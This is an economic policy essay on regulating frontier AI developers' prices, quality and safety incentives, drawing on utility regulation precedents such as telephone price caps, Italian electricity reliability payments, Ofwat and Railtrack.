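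Energy regulators usually avoid this by letting firms pass on fuel costs that are outside their control. Computing costs are less clearly outside a developer's control, because Google supplies its own computing power and Anthropic buys from two of its shareholders. If developers could pass on these costs automatically, a company that owned both the developer and its computing supplier could take its profit on the computing power and leave customers no better off.

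Cowan thinks the hardest problem is commitment. Once a developer has spent $5 billion on training, it will keep serving customers at any price above $2 a unit. A regulator under pressure from those customers could cut the cap to $2.10, and the harm would become visible only when the next model failed to appear. Developers can foresee this, so they may invest less from the start. English water companies have some protection because the law requires their regulator to let them earn a reasonable return.

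Price caps have a fairly good record in telephone services. Every US state used rate-of-return regulation for local telephone companies in 1985, but by 1999 only 12 did, and 35 used price caps. The research Cowan reviews links price caps and similar schemes to more modern networks, and caps to lower costs where there was enough local competition. Business customers paid less for local calls under caps, but households did not. Local calls also changed little over the period, which made their price easier to cap. Cowan suspects that caps suit industries with spare capacity better than growing ones with large investment plans, and frontier AI is growing about as fast as any industry ever has.

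### When only the developer knows its costs

A regulator that relies on a developer's own cost figures gives it a reason to exaggerate. In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out what a regulator should do if it knows the range of possible costs but not the firm's actual cost. If the regulator can tax and subsidise the firm, it should set the price at:

p(c) = c + (1 − α) × F(c)/f(c)

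In this formula, c is the firm's cost per unit, F(c) is the probability that the cost is c or less, f(c) is the probability density at c, and α is again the weight on profit. The extra term is there because the firm can gain by overstating its cost. The more a firm may sell after reporting a cost of c, the more a lower-cost firm gains by also reporting c, and the more the regulator must pay that firm to tell the truth. Keeping the price above cost reduces sales and so reduces those payments.

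Suppose the cost could be anywhere between $1 and $3 with equal probability, and the regulator cares only about customers. Then F(c)/f(c) = c − 1, so the price is 2c − 1, and a cost of $2 gives a price of $3. If customers buy 6 − p billion units at a price of p, and we leave out training costs for now, the scheme looks like this:

| Cost per unit | Price | Units sold | Subsidy or tax | Firm's profit |
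| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $1 | 5 billion | $6 billion subsidy | $6 billion |
| $2 | $3 | 3 billion | $1 billion tax | $2 billion |
| $3 | $5 | 1 billion | $2 billion tax | $0 |

A firm with a cost of $2 per unit makes $2 billion if it reports that cost truthfully. If it claimed $1, it would lose $1 on each of 5 billion units and collect the $6 billion subsidy, which leaves $1 billion. If it claimed $3, it would also make $1 billion.

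The scheme would be hard to defend in public because the government pays $6 billion to the most efficient developer, and the least efficient one charges $5, more than the $4.50 it would charge without regulation.

Training costs add another condition, a minimum level of output. Mishra and Patil (2025), in *Undominated monopoly regulation*, look for schemes that a regulator could not improve on for one possible cost without doing worse for another. In all of these schemes, a firm that operates must produce enough that its customers' benefit, after paying the ordinary market price, at least equals the fixed cost, which here is the cost of training. With a training cost of $2 billion, the minimum in the example is 2 billion units, and the Baron-Myerson rule shuts out any developer whose cost per unit is above $2.50. The minimum is useful because it doesn't depend on the regulator's guesses about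 the cost per unit. But Mishra and Patil assume that the regulator knows the fixed cost, and the cost of the next training run is one of the things an AI regulator would be least sure of.

Many governments can't or won't pay subsidies of this kind, and the European Union tightly restricts state aid to companies. In *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (first version 2025), Wei and Zou (2026) study a regulator that can tax but not subsidize. Under certain conditions, the best policy is a progressive price cap, with no tax up to a benchmark price and a rising tax above it. In one illustration, prices run from 0 to 1 and the tax is half of any excess over 0.5. If a firm charges 0.6, the tax is 0.05, so customers pay 0.65 and buy 0.35 units instead of 0.40. A firm with high costs can stay in business by charging more and losing some sales, whereas a hard cap might force it to close.

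Wei and Zou also find that doing nothing is more likely to be the regulator's best choice when high costs are common, when customers don't respond much to price, or when the regulator cares less about moving money from the firm to its customers. Customers who badly need the best model may well keep buying when the price rises, so the case for a tax is weaker for the customers a developer can most easily overcharge. The tax would do little to lower the price, and these customers would end up paying much of it.

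A regulator that knows almost nothing about costs or demand could still set a price cap. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, assume it knows only the most that any customer would pay, v, and wants to limit its worst possible mistake. If it cares only about customers, it should set the cap at v/2. A lower cap risks stopping a worthwhile firm from producing, and a higher one risks letting a low-cost firm charge too much. If v is $10, the cap is $5, just enough to cover the $15 billion training run in the earlier example. For frontier AI, though, the customer willing to pay the most might be a drug company that would pay thousands of dollars, and a cap at half that amount would protect hardly anyone.

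Sometimes a regulator can control capacity but not price or output. After Alaska Airlines merged with Hawaiian Airlines, for instance, the combined company had to keep at least 90% of its earlier flights or seats on certain routes for six years. *Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (Zou, 2026) finds that a single minimum level of capacity can be the best policy in such cases. Once the firm has paid for the capacity, it considers only the cost of using it, so it sells more than it otherwise would. A drawback is that firms with high running costs may leave some of their capacity idle.

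A regulator could similarly require a developer to have a certain amount of computing power for serving customers. But a developer can use spare chips for training, whereas Zou's monopolist can only serve customers with its capacity or leave it idle. Unless the regulator checked how the developer used its chips, the rule would encourage larger training runs, much as rate-of-return regulation does.

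### Using rivals as a yardstick

If the regulator oversees several firms, it can use their costs to set one another's prices. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms. Suppose companies A and B both have costs of $3 a unit, and each may charge what the other spends. If A cuts its cost to $2.50, it still charges $3 and keeps 50 cents a unit, while B may charge only $2.50 and loses 50 cents a unit until it catches up. Neither can raise its own price by spending more. Shleifer compared the idea to Medicare, the US health programme for older people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each diagnosis.

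Yardstick competition works best when the firms' unavoidable costs rise and fall together. Cowan notes that regulators typically use it for regional monopolies, such as water companies, which don't compete for the same customers. Because AI developers do, customers in the example would leave A for B, the inefficient company, which has the lower price.

Choosing which companies to compare is also difficult. In the earlier example of a leader and a cheap follower that split the market, the leader's average cost was $4 and the follower's was $2.20. A leader that could charge only $2.20 would lose $4.5 billion, which is exactly what the follower saved by not going first. Comparing only the leaders leaves about four companies, with different models and arrangements for computing power. One unusual training run would noticeably change the price that the others could charge. The four companies could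 also let their costs drift upwards together, because if they all spend $4 a unit, they may all charge $4.

A more recent design, from Yang and Zentefis's *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition* (2023), applies to competing firms. Each firm posts a price, and the regulator sets a price cap for each firm based on the other firms' prices. A firm whose price is above its cap may not sell. Customers choose among the remaining firms, and each firm pays a tax or receives a subsidy that depends on its own price. Yang and Zentefis prove that, within a very broad class of ways to regulate the market, any efficient one is equivalent to a scheme of this kind.

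In their two-firm example, customers value each product at between 0 and 1. A firm's cap is about 0.12 if its rival posts a price of zero, and rises to about 0.27 if the rival's price is too high to attract any customers. A firm that posts a low price therefore faces less competition from firms that post high ones.

Yang and Zentefis assume that firms' costs are independent, so having only a few dissimilar firms is much less of a problem for their scheme than for Shleifer's. But their scheme requires the regulator to know how costs and customers' valuations are distributed, move money between customers and firms, and make the firms compete only on price. It also assumes that products and technology stay fixed, which fits frontier AI poorly. The penalty for overpricing is exclusion, and excluding one of four leading developers could leave the market more concentrated.

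### Equal access and the innovation objection

The strongest advocates of utility-style rules for AI worry as much about how a developer treats other companies as about the general level of prices. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a developer can sell access to its model while offering its own applications to the same customers. It could charge outside companies more than its own divisions, give its own products early access to a better version, or cut off a competitor. It could also copy a successful application, and investors who expect this may not fund the application.

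Their most drastic remedy is to separate the businesses. A US law of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, so that they could not favour their own cargo over their customers'. A milder remedy is equal access, which lets the company stay in both businesses but requires it to serve everyone on similar terms, usually at published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman say that equal access needs a pricing rule, because without one a company can shut out a rival by charging it an impossible price. In some industries regulators have gone further and set the rates themselves, allowing a reasonable return on capital.

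Requiring a developer to charge every customer the same price may achieve little on its own. Suppose a developer spends $2 to serve a unit of its model and charges everyone $3, including its own coding-assistant division. If that division sells the assistant for $3 a unit, a rival that pays $3 for the model and matches the assistant's price earns nothing. The developer still makes $1, because the $3 its division pays stays within the company. The regulator therefore has to check the gap between the price of the model and the price of the finished product, as telephone regulators do when a network owner also sells calls. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that equal-access rules are harder to enforce than separation.

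Published prices also weaken price competition in a market with about four leading sellers. A developer that can't offer a customer a private discount has less reason to cut prices, and its rivals can follow its prices more easily. An equal-access rule would also need exceptions for customers who plan to misuse a model or train a competing one on its answers. Developers could interpret both exceptions too broadly to keep out ordinary rivals, so the regulator would need a quick way to settle disputes.

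Goldstein and Salib object to utility regulation mainly because of its effect on innovation. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. As Goldstein and Salib describe that work, innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from being ahead. Patents involve a similar trade-off, in which society accepts temporarily high prices in return for an invention. Goldstein and Salib think frontier AI may already be close to the best balance between competition and profit.

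The risk of failure makes this objection stronger. Suppose a $5 billion training run has a one-in-four chance of producing a model that people will pay for. A developer then needs $20 billion from each success, after serving costs, to break even on average. If a price cap let it recover only the $5 billion it spent on the successful model, it would expect to lose $3.75 billion on each attempt. The regulator could count failed runs as allowable costs, but then customers would pay for them and the developer would have less reason to avoid them.

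Goldstein and Salib also doubt that regulators can judge what to build. Under utility regulation, the government either sets quality standards for a protected company or specifies what it wants and invites companies to bid to supply it. They argue that nobody can forecast how AI will develop well enough to do either, and that progress depends on many companies making large bets, most of which fail.

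Narechania and Sitaraman think that regulation can encourage innovation, but they mean innovation by companies that build applications on top of the models, so both arguments can be right. A cap on the price of the newest model reduces the reward for training it, while an equal-access rule protects companies that depend on the model and leaves the developer free to choose its price. The rule does stop the developer from reserving its best model for its own products, but that threatens training less than a cap would. On present evidence, the case for equal access is considerably stronger than the case for setting rates.

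### Would it be better to act further down the supply chain?

Qian and colleagues model a supply chain with one developer and two competing companies that fine-tune its model and sell applications to consumers. They compare subsidies for the computing power used in fine-tuning with policies that strengthen price competition between the two companies, such as making prices easier to compare. These price policies do not cap the developer's prices. As an example of a subsidy, they cite Beijing's commitment of 100 million yuan a year for computing power.

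Stronger price competition helps consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, and subsidies help only when these are cheap. Lower prices reduce what application companies earn from improving their products, so they may invest less in fine-tuning, and consumers can lose more from worse products than they gain from lower prices. As computing gets cheaper, price competition may stop helping consumers and subsidies may start to, so the right policy could change within a few years.

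Both kinds of policy can sometimes raise all three companies' profits and benefit consumers. Qian and colleagues' model shows that a regulator can't judge a pricing policy by prices alone. But the model includes only one developer, so it can't show how a policy would affect competition between frontier developers.

### What evidence would justify a cap?

Narechania and Sitaraman say that developers might use their market power to raise prices, but a regulator would need evidence that they had done so. A wide margin over the cost of serving a model isn't sufficient evidence, as Anthropic's accounts showed.

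A better measure is the return on everything the developer spent, including on failed training runs. Suppose it spends $20 billion on four training runs, one succeeds, and the successful model earns $24 billion after serving costs over two years. The return is roughly 10% a year, which is modest for such a risky business, even if the developer charged twice the cost of serving throughout. If the model and its successor each earned $60 billion, the regulator would have reason to suspect market power.

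The regulator would then need to rule out a shortage as the cause of high prices. In a shortage, prices can be high even though a developer sells all it can, so evidence of market power would have to show that the developer is selling less than it could. Idle chips alongside high prices would be strong evidence, but a developer can usually use spare chips for research. The regulator would therefore have to look at how the developer divides its computing power between customers and research, and whether it turns away customers who would pay more than the cost of serving them.

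The regulator should also identify who is overpaying. It could look at what customers did after a developer raised the price of a finished task by 5% or 10%. If most moved to another model, a cap would be unnecessary. If drug companies stayed for a year or more because no other model could do the work, the regulator could cap the price for that use alone.

Even then, it would be sensible to exempt each model from the cap for its first year. The developer could profit from being ahead, and in most cases competitors would bring the price down before the cap applied, so the cap would matter only where none had caught up. The developer would have to be required to keep selling the model after that year, since it could otherwise avoid the cap by withdrawing it.

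The cap should also expire unless the regulator finds market power again. Stephen Littlechild, the economist who designed British Telecom's cap, meant it to "hold the fort" until competition arrived, which took almost two decades.

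## What happens to quality when price is controlled?

A price cap limits what a developer can charge, but the developer can still save money by lowering quality, for example by responding more slowly, allowing fewer requests or running a smaller model. Whether it does so depends on how many customers would notice and leave, and how much profit it would lose as a result.

### The marginal customer and the average customer

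A monopolist may choose the wrong quality even without a price cap. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributed this to information about customers that prices don't convey. Sheshinski (1976) extended the analysis to firms whose price, quality or output a regulator controls.

Let P(x, q) be the price at which a firm can sell x units of quality q, and C(x, q) the cost of producing them. P_q is how much a little extra quality adds to that price, and C_q is how much it adds to the cost. The firm's profit is xP − C, so it raises quality until:

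x · P_q(x, q) = C_q(x, q)

In this condition, P_q is what the extra quality is worth to the marginal customer, who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. Everyone pays the same price, so the firm can charge everyone only as much more as that customer will accept. The benefit to society is what the improvement is worth to all the customers added together, so the best quality satisfies:

x · (average of P_q over all customers) = C_q(x, q)

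Quality is too low if the marginal customer values it less than the average customer does, and too high if the marginal customer values it more.

Suppose a developer sells 100 million units, half to law firms and half to casual users, and could make its model more accurate for $100 million. Law firms value the improvement at $3 a unit. Casual users, who are close to giving up the service, value it at 50 cents. The developer can raise the price by only 50 cents without losing them, which brings in $50 million, so it turns down an improvement worth $175 million to its customers. Now suppose the $100 million would buy a livelier speaking voice instead, worth $1.50 a unit to casual users and 10 cents to law firms. The developer can raise the price by $1.50 and still keep the law firms, because the service is worth far more to them than they pay. This brings in $150 million, so the developer adds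 the voice, even though it is worth only $80 million to customers.

A regulator that wants to correct this must know the average valuation of quality, but market prices reveal only the marginal one. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation might have some attractions here. For example, it encourages a developer to buy spare chips, which could make answers faster and outages rarer.

### What a binding cap changes

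Once the price is fixed at p, better quality can raise revenue only by raising sales. The developer keeps improving its service only while:

(p − C_x) · ∂x/∂q ≥ C_q

C_x is the cost of serving one more unit, so the first bracket is the margin, and ∂x/∂q is how many more units the developer sells when quality rises.

Suppose an upgrade costs $100 million and lets a developer sell 100 million more units, each of which costs $2 to serve. At a price of $4, the developer makes $2 on each extra unit, or $200 million in total, so it goes ahead. Under a cap of $2.80, it makes only 80 cents on each, or $80 million in total, so it drops the upgrade. If existing customers buy 5 billion units and the upgrade would have made each one worth 10 cents more to them, they lose $500 million of benefit. The developer doesn't count that benefit because it can't charge them for any of it.

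By the same arithmetic, holding the price down makes it more tempting to cut quality. Suppose the developer could save 50 cents a unit by running a cheaper model. At a price of $4, it would come out ahead as long as it lost less than 20% of its sales. At $2.80, it could lose up to 38%, because each lost sale would have earned less profit.

A price cap doesn't always lower quality. The lower price may bring in customers who respond strongly to improvements, and the extra sales can make up for the smaller margin. But in the example, the upgrade has to add 125 million units of sales to break even at $2.80, compared with 50 million at $4.

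Competition helps protect quality for a similar reason. When several developers sell close substitutes, an upgrade wins customers from rivals and a downgrade quickly loses them, so even a developer under a price cap has to match its rivals' quality. But a price cap is easiest to justify for customers who have no alternative, such as a drug company that only one model can serve. Those customers will tolerate a good deal of deterioration before they leave, so the cap would apply where quality is least protected.

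### What customers can see and what they can't

Customers of an AI service notice slow answers, outages and usage limits. A business that runs the same kind of task thousands of times can also measure how often the model succeeds. No regulator has capped frontier developers' prices, but flat monthly subscriptions roughly show how a developer behaves when its revenue per customer is fixed. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for subscribers, saying that some people were running its coding tool around the clock and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. Heavy users noticed at once, complained, and could compare the new limits with what competitors offered.

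A switch to a cheaper model is much harder to detect, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) looked for such switches in 31 commercial services that ran Meta's open-weight Llama models. They had the original models, so they could compare the spread of answers from each service with the spread from the original. Eleven services gave measurably different answers, so customers who asked for a particular model often got something else. The test doesn't prove that anyone meant to cheat, because a company can cause these differences by setting the model up differently as well as by compressing it to save computing power.

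Outsiders have no original copy of a closed model to compare with the one they are served. In August 2025 Claude users complained that its answers had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of cutting costs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs, one of which affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It had missed the problem in its own tests and took weeks to sort it out. If the developer needed weeks, a customer had little chance of telling whether the cause was a bug or deliberate cost-cutting.

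Privacy is even harder to judge from outside. Customers can read the terms. In August 2025, for example, they could read that Anthropic was starting to use consumers' chats for training unless they opted out, and would keep those chats for five years instead of 30 days. But they can't see who has access to the stored data or whether the company deletes it on time.

If nobody can detect a cut in quality, the developer profits from it whatever the price, so a price cap doesn't create the temptation. But a cap reduces what the developer stands to lose if the cut is discovered. In the example, each unit of lost sales costs it $2 at the higher price and only 80 cents at the lower one.

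### Power cuts under price caps

Electricity distribution offers the best evidence on how price caps affect quality because power cuts are easy to count. Regulators usually track how many minutes the average customer is without power each year and how often the supply fails.

The main US study, by Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010), covers 1993 to 1999. *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (Brown and Sappington, 2023) reports the study's finding that incentive regulation, which includes price caps, was associated with longer power cuts. Quality did not deteriorate in this way where the scheme included explicit financial penalties for poor service. This is consistent with the theory, since a penalty gives the firm a reason to care about customers who can't leave. The study recorded only whether a utility had quality rules, so it provides little evidence on how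 large the penalties need to be.

*Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (Joskow, 2014) reports that in Britain, both the number of interruptions and the minutes lost per customer fell after 1990, when price-capped private companies took over distribution. But Britain privatised and restructured the industry at the same time as it introduced the caps, and Joskow warns that the effects are difficult to separate. Regulators also tend to add quality incentives to price caps eventually, so many studies of price caps are studies of caps combined with quality rules. In Ontario, reliability had declined after ten years of incentive regulation, according to *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009).

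Paying companies for quality seems to help, but the size of the effect is much less certain. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) examined 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2003 and 2019. After regulators tied money to quality, power cuts became on average 40% shorter and 45% less frequent. I would not expect gains that large from companies that already perform well, and other improvements over the period may account for part of the change.

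*The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a smaller study by Malla, covers 62 American utilities from 1998 to 2011. It is a student paper. Customers of utilities with quality standards were without power for an average of 108 minutes a year, against 144 minutes for customers of other utilities. Once differences such as utility size, customer density and the share of lines underground were taken into account, the standards accounted for a reduction of less than 4% in the length of power cuts and had no statistically significant effect on their frequency. Simple comparisons between AI developers could mislead in the same way, because a developer with good scores may have customers who are easier to serve.

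Italy's regulator tried to supply the number that Spence said was missing. It surveyed customers about what reliability was worth to them and set the payment at 18 euro cents per minute per kilowatt for households and 36 cents for other customers. Each district's reward or penalty is:

minutes better or worse than target × (€0.18 × average household load + €0.36 × average other load)

In a district where each group uses 10,000 kilowatts on average, a distributor that beats the target by ten minutes earns €54,000. Targets tightened every year, and those for districts of similar population density converged on the same standard.

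Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi's *Incentives to Quality and Investment* tracks the largest Italian electricity distributor across 115 zones from 2004 to 2009. Penalties led to more investment, especially in the quarter of zones with the worst service. Rewards had an effect only in the best quarter, and neither made a detectable difference in zones with average service. Some of the rewards therefore moved money from customers to the company without improving service further. The pricing rules also favored quality, because the price cap covered only operating costs. Customers paid for capital separately, at a fixed rate of return, so the distributor could invest in reliability without reducing its margin. A cap on an AI developer's whole price would not protect investment in this way.

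Britain's regulator was less confident that it could value quality. After a 2003 blackout in London, it introduced payments for the reliability of the high-voltage network that implied a value of £33,000 per megawatt-hour of electricity not supplied. According to Joskow, that was about ten times the value implied by the comparable scheme for local networks. The regulator said it had chosen the figure to get managers' attention, not to estimate what customers had lost. If two schemes for something as uniform as electricity can differ tenfold, a regulator would struggle to value an extra percentage point of accuracy in legal research.

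### Water, rail and the quality nobody measures

The water industry in England and Wales shows that adding quality targets to a price cap isn't enough to ensure companies meet them. Ofwat, the regulator, has capped companies' prices since privatisation in 1989, and also rewards or penalises them for results such as leakage and interruptions to supply. In October 2024 it ordered companies to return about £158 million to customers for missing their targets.

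Much of the public anger, however, has been about storm overflows, which release untreated sewage into rivers and the sea when sewers fill up. Only about 7% of overflows had monitors in 2010. All of them did by the end of 2023, and in 2024 the monitors recorded 3.6 million hours of spills. Companies had also been reporting much of their own performance. In 2019 Ofwat announced a £126 million package of fines and customer rebates against Southern Water, which had deliberately misreported how its sewage works were performing.

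Critics blame Ofwat for holding bills down while the pipes aged. Its 2024 review let average bills rise by 36% before inflation over five years to pay for a £104 billion programme. But the price cap was only one influence on river quality. Several companies had also borrowed heavily and paid large dividends, and environmental enforcement was weak. It is hard to say how much cleaner higher prices would have made the rivers, because companies could have paid the extra money to shareholders.

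Railtrack, the private company that owned Britain's railway tracks, is a more serious example. Its regulator required it to cut its charges to train companies by 2% a year after inflation. Railtrack also had to compensate train companies for delays, which gave it a reason to avoid closing lines for repairs. On 17 October 2000, a cracked rail broke up under an express train near Hatfield, north of London. The derailment killed four people and injured more than 70. Railtrack had known about the cracking, and replacement rail had been delivered months earlier, but nobody had installed it.

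The price control was not solely to blame for this either. Railtrack had handed maintenance to contractors, lost much of its own engineering expertise and kept poor records of the condition of its track. Traffic was growing, and engineers did not fully understand this kind of cracking. A court later fined both the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, and Railtrack's successor for breaking safety law. But the price control did nothing to correct these failures, and the payments for delays rewarded punctuality over the condition of the rails, which was harder to measure.

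An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. If it penalised slow answers but not wrong ones, a developer could comply by switching to a smaller, faster model. Self-reporting would be as risky as it was at Southern Water, particularly for privacy.

Other features of these industries don't apply to AI. Rails and sewers wear out over decades, so an owner can skimp for years before the damage shows, and repairs also take years. A model doesn't wear out, but a developer can replace it with a cheaper one during a busy afternoon and restore it that evening. An annual inspection would be useless for detecting such a change.

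A model is far easier to inspect than a sewer, because anyone with an account can test it at any hour. A regulator could require the developer to deposit a reference copy of each model it sells, then compare the copy's answers with those that paying customers receive, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin did with Llama. The regulator would have to use ordinary accounts, since a developer that recognised its requests could send them to a better model than customers get.

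### Regulating a menu of qualities and prices

Both the cap and the quality standard assume that a firm sells one product to everyone. AI developers usually offer several, from free or cheap models to expensive ones. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Quality of Service* points out that when customers choose between grades of service, their choices show what quality is worth to them, so the regulator no longer has to estimate the average value customers place on it. It also suggests refunding customers who get a lower grade than promised. If a good model costs $4 a unit and a basic one $2.50, a customer who paid for the good one and got the basic one would get $1.50 back.

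*Inequality-Aware Regulation* (Mäkimattila, 2026) studies how much of a monopolist's menu of qualities and prices a regulator should control. A customer who buys quality q at price p gains θ·v(q) − p, where θ is how much that customer will pay for quality. Supplying quality q costs the firm βq, and only the firm knows β. The regulator can require the menu to include certain options but doesn't stop the firm from adding others. It cares more about customers than about profit, and most about customers who can't pay much.

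The best policy in this model is to require one or more affordable basic options and let the firm design and price everything above them. Profits from premium customers help pay for the low basic price. Premium customers gain too, because the firm can't charge them so much that they would prefer the basic option.

The paper includes a numerical example in which θ is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The firm's cost is 1, but the regulator knows only that it lies somewhere between 0.9 and 2.2. For the customers least willing to pay, the efficient quality would be 0.5. Working through the formulas gives:

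| Regulator's priority | Required options | Quality for the customers least willing to pay | Share of customers choosing a required option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | None | 0 | None |
| Somewhat more weight on those who pay less | A range | 0.41 | 76% |
| Only the quarter who would pay least | One | 0.21 | 32% |

The regulator that cares most about poorer customers requires the lower quality for the basic option, because a very good basic option would tempt premium customers to trade down and so reduce the revenue that keeps the basic price low. For poorer customers, the lower price more than makes up for the lower quality.

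Mäkimattila's other main result is that the regulator should set only the basic options when only the firm knows its costs. If the regulator also knew them and gave every customer's welfare some weight, it would set the whole menu and leave the firm just breaking even. Suppose a unit of quality costs either $1 or $2 to provide. To keep the higher-cost firm in business, the regulator has to let the price cover $2, which gives the lower-cost firm an extra dollar. Requiring one more unit of quality on a billion sales would therefore give the lower-cost firm an extra $1 billion, and refusing to allow the higher price would risk closing the higher-cost one. Not knowing the firm's costs becomes more expensive as the regulator requires more quality.

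The regulator can reduce the problem by letting firms choose between requirements. New York lets broadband companies provide either a slower basic service under a lower price cap or a faster one under a higher cap. In Mäkimattila's model, firms with lower costs choose the higher basic quality, so the regulator can infer something about a firm's costs from its choice.

For frontier AI, a licence along these lines would require a basic service with a maximum price, a minimum success rate on common tasks, and limits on outages and delays. The developer would set its own price for its newest model, which would preserve most of the reward for training it. A regulator could go further and control every option on the menu. In Mäkimattila's model, the regulator would then hold premium quality below what an unregulated monopolist would offer, to discourage low-cost firms from posing as high-cost ones.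 Applied to AI, this would stop some developers from selling the best service they could provide, which is a large sacrifice in return for better information about costs.

The economic model assumes a single seller, a fixed technology, and quality that the regulator can verify. Frontier AI has several sellers, whose cheap models already cover ordinary needs, so requiring a basic option might change little today. It would matter more if one developer pulled far ahead or hidden downgrades became common in cheaper services.

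A basic option is also less useful to the customers most exposed to a developer's market power, who need the best model and have no substitute. Mäkimattila treats willingness to pay mainly as a sign of income, but a hospital may pay a lot because its patients need the quality. When willingness to pay reflects need, the best policy can instead be to require one excellent option at a price below cost and let the firm design the cheaper ones. Mäkimattila shows this only for a regulator that knows the firm's costs.

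## Does competition make frontier developers more careful or less?

A hospital that gets a worse model than it paid for can complain, or switch once another developer catches up, but people harmed by somebody else's use of a model can do neither. Rules about price and quality therefore don't settle how competition affects safety, and economic theory gives reasons to expect that it could both improve safety and worsen it.

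### Harm that falls on outsiders

Let x be a developer's spending on safety and π(x) the chance of a serious accident, which falls as x rises. An accident would cost the developer L in lost business, repairs and fines, and it would cost outsiders H. A developer that cares only about profit keeps spending until another dollar saves it a dollar:

−π′(x) · L = 1

The best level for society as a whole satisfies:

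−π′(x) · (L + H) = 1

The number of developers can change L, but H is missing from the first condition whether there is one developer or twenty.

Suppose an accident at any developer would frighten customers, cost the industry $12 billion in future profit, and do $50 billion of harm to outsiders. For $100 million, a developer can cut its chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. A monopolist would bear the industry's entire loss, so the cut saves it $120 million on average, and it spends the money. One of four equal competitors would bear a quarter of the loss and save only $30 million, so it doesn't. But if the next cut, from 2% to 1%, costs $150 million, the monopolist won't pay for it either, even though it would spare outsiders $500 million of expected harm.

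Making developers pay for the harm they cause would move some of H into L. That would require a law, though, and a developer can't pay more than it has.

### Rivalry, profit and output

Vipra and Korinek consider how competition could make developers either more or less careful. Competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research and release dangerous capabilities before society has prepared for them. In that case, a responsible monopolist would be preferable to breakneck competition, and a regulator could monitor a few developers more easily than many. One developer's choices can also weaken another's precautions. After Meta released its Llama model, researchers used it to devise attacks that got around the safety restrictions in ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

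The argument depends on the monopolist being responsible. Vipra and Korinek noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to put safety first but still had a profit motive and large investors who might want something else.

However, a developer earning monopoly profits can afford larger training runs, and it may have enough buying power to get chips and engineers on better terms than a smaller company. If more capable models are more dangerous, concentration increases the risk by speeding up progress. A rich developer can also spend more on lobbying, which raises the risk of regulatory capture, where the regulator serves the companies rather than the public.

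Anthropic's accounts partly fit this second argument. Its wide margin on serving customers helped pay for training and research in the first half of 2026, but didn't cover all its costs. Investors who expect large profits later can also pay for rapid growth, so holding down today's price might not slow a developer much.

Vipra and Korinek add that a monopolist can reduce harm by restricting output. If customers buy 6 − p billion units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $2 to serve, competition brings the price down to $2 and sales up to 4 billion units. A monopolist charges $4 and sells 2 billion. The 2 billion units it doesn't sell would have been worth $2 billion more to customers than they cost to supply. But if each unit does $1.50 of harm to outsiders, the lower output also prevents $3 billion of harm, so society is better off with the monopoly. The same is true whenever the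 harm exceeds $1 per unit.

A successful price cap would bring back those sales and the harm that came with them. But this argument applies only to harms that grow with use, such as fraud or bad advice passed on to others. The theft of a finished model, or an accident during training, can happen before the developer has sold anything. High prices are also a crude safeguard, since they may deter a student but not a well-funded criminal.

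### The price of computing power

A government that wanted to slow a race could make its main input dearer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between making a system perform better and making it safer. The cost of making a system safe, compared with an equally capable unsafe one, is known as the safety tax. The main variables are:

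| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| r | Price of a unit of compute |
| X_s, X_p | Compute that a developer spends on safety and on performance |
| s, p | The safety and performance that result |
| α, β | How fast safety and performance grow with the compute spent on each |
| θ | How much harder safety becomes as performance improves |
| A, B | How productive the developer is at safety and at performance |
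| d | What a disaster costs the developer itself |

Each developer produces performance and safety according to:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

The chance that a developer avoids causing a disaster is s/(1 + s), so s = 9 means 90%. Its chance of winning the race, q, is its share of the total performance of all developers. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the chance that none does. With the prize for winning set at 1, each developer maximises:

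σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

For identical developers, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if:

θ > α/β

Putting the performance equation into the safety equation shows why:

s = (A/B^θ) · X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling everything multiplies s by 0.84, so a developer that had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster now has about 88%. At θ = 0.5, the chance rises to about 91.5%. Dearer compute leads developers to buy less for both purposes, which helps in the first case and hurts in the second. (One sentence in the paper's introduction puts the condition the other way round, but the abstract and the algebra agree on this version.)

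Rate-of-return regulation and minimum-capacity rules, both covered in the discussion of price, reward a developer for having more chips. If θ is above the threshold and the developer can use those chips for training, either policy could reduce safety in the same way as cheaper compute. Below the threshold, the extra chips would improve safety.

Nobody knows which side of the threshold frontier AI is on. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 result that language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they get bigger, but this is weak evidence about agents that can break into computers.

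Jensen and colleagues also consider charging developers different prices. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety instead of performance. This is a mathematical version of the responsible monopolist argument. A moderate discount can make a safe outcome less likely, because the favoured developer is still racing and can buy more compute.

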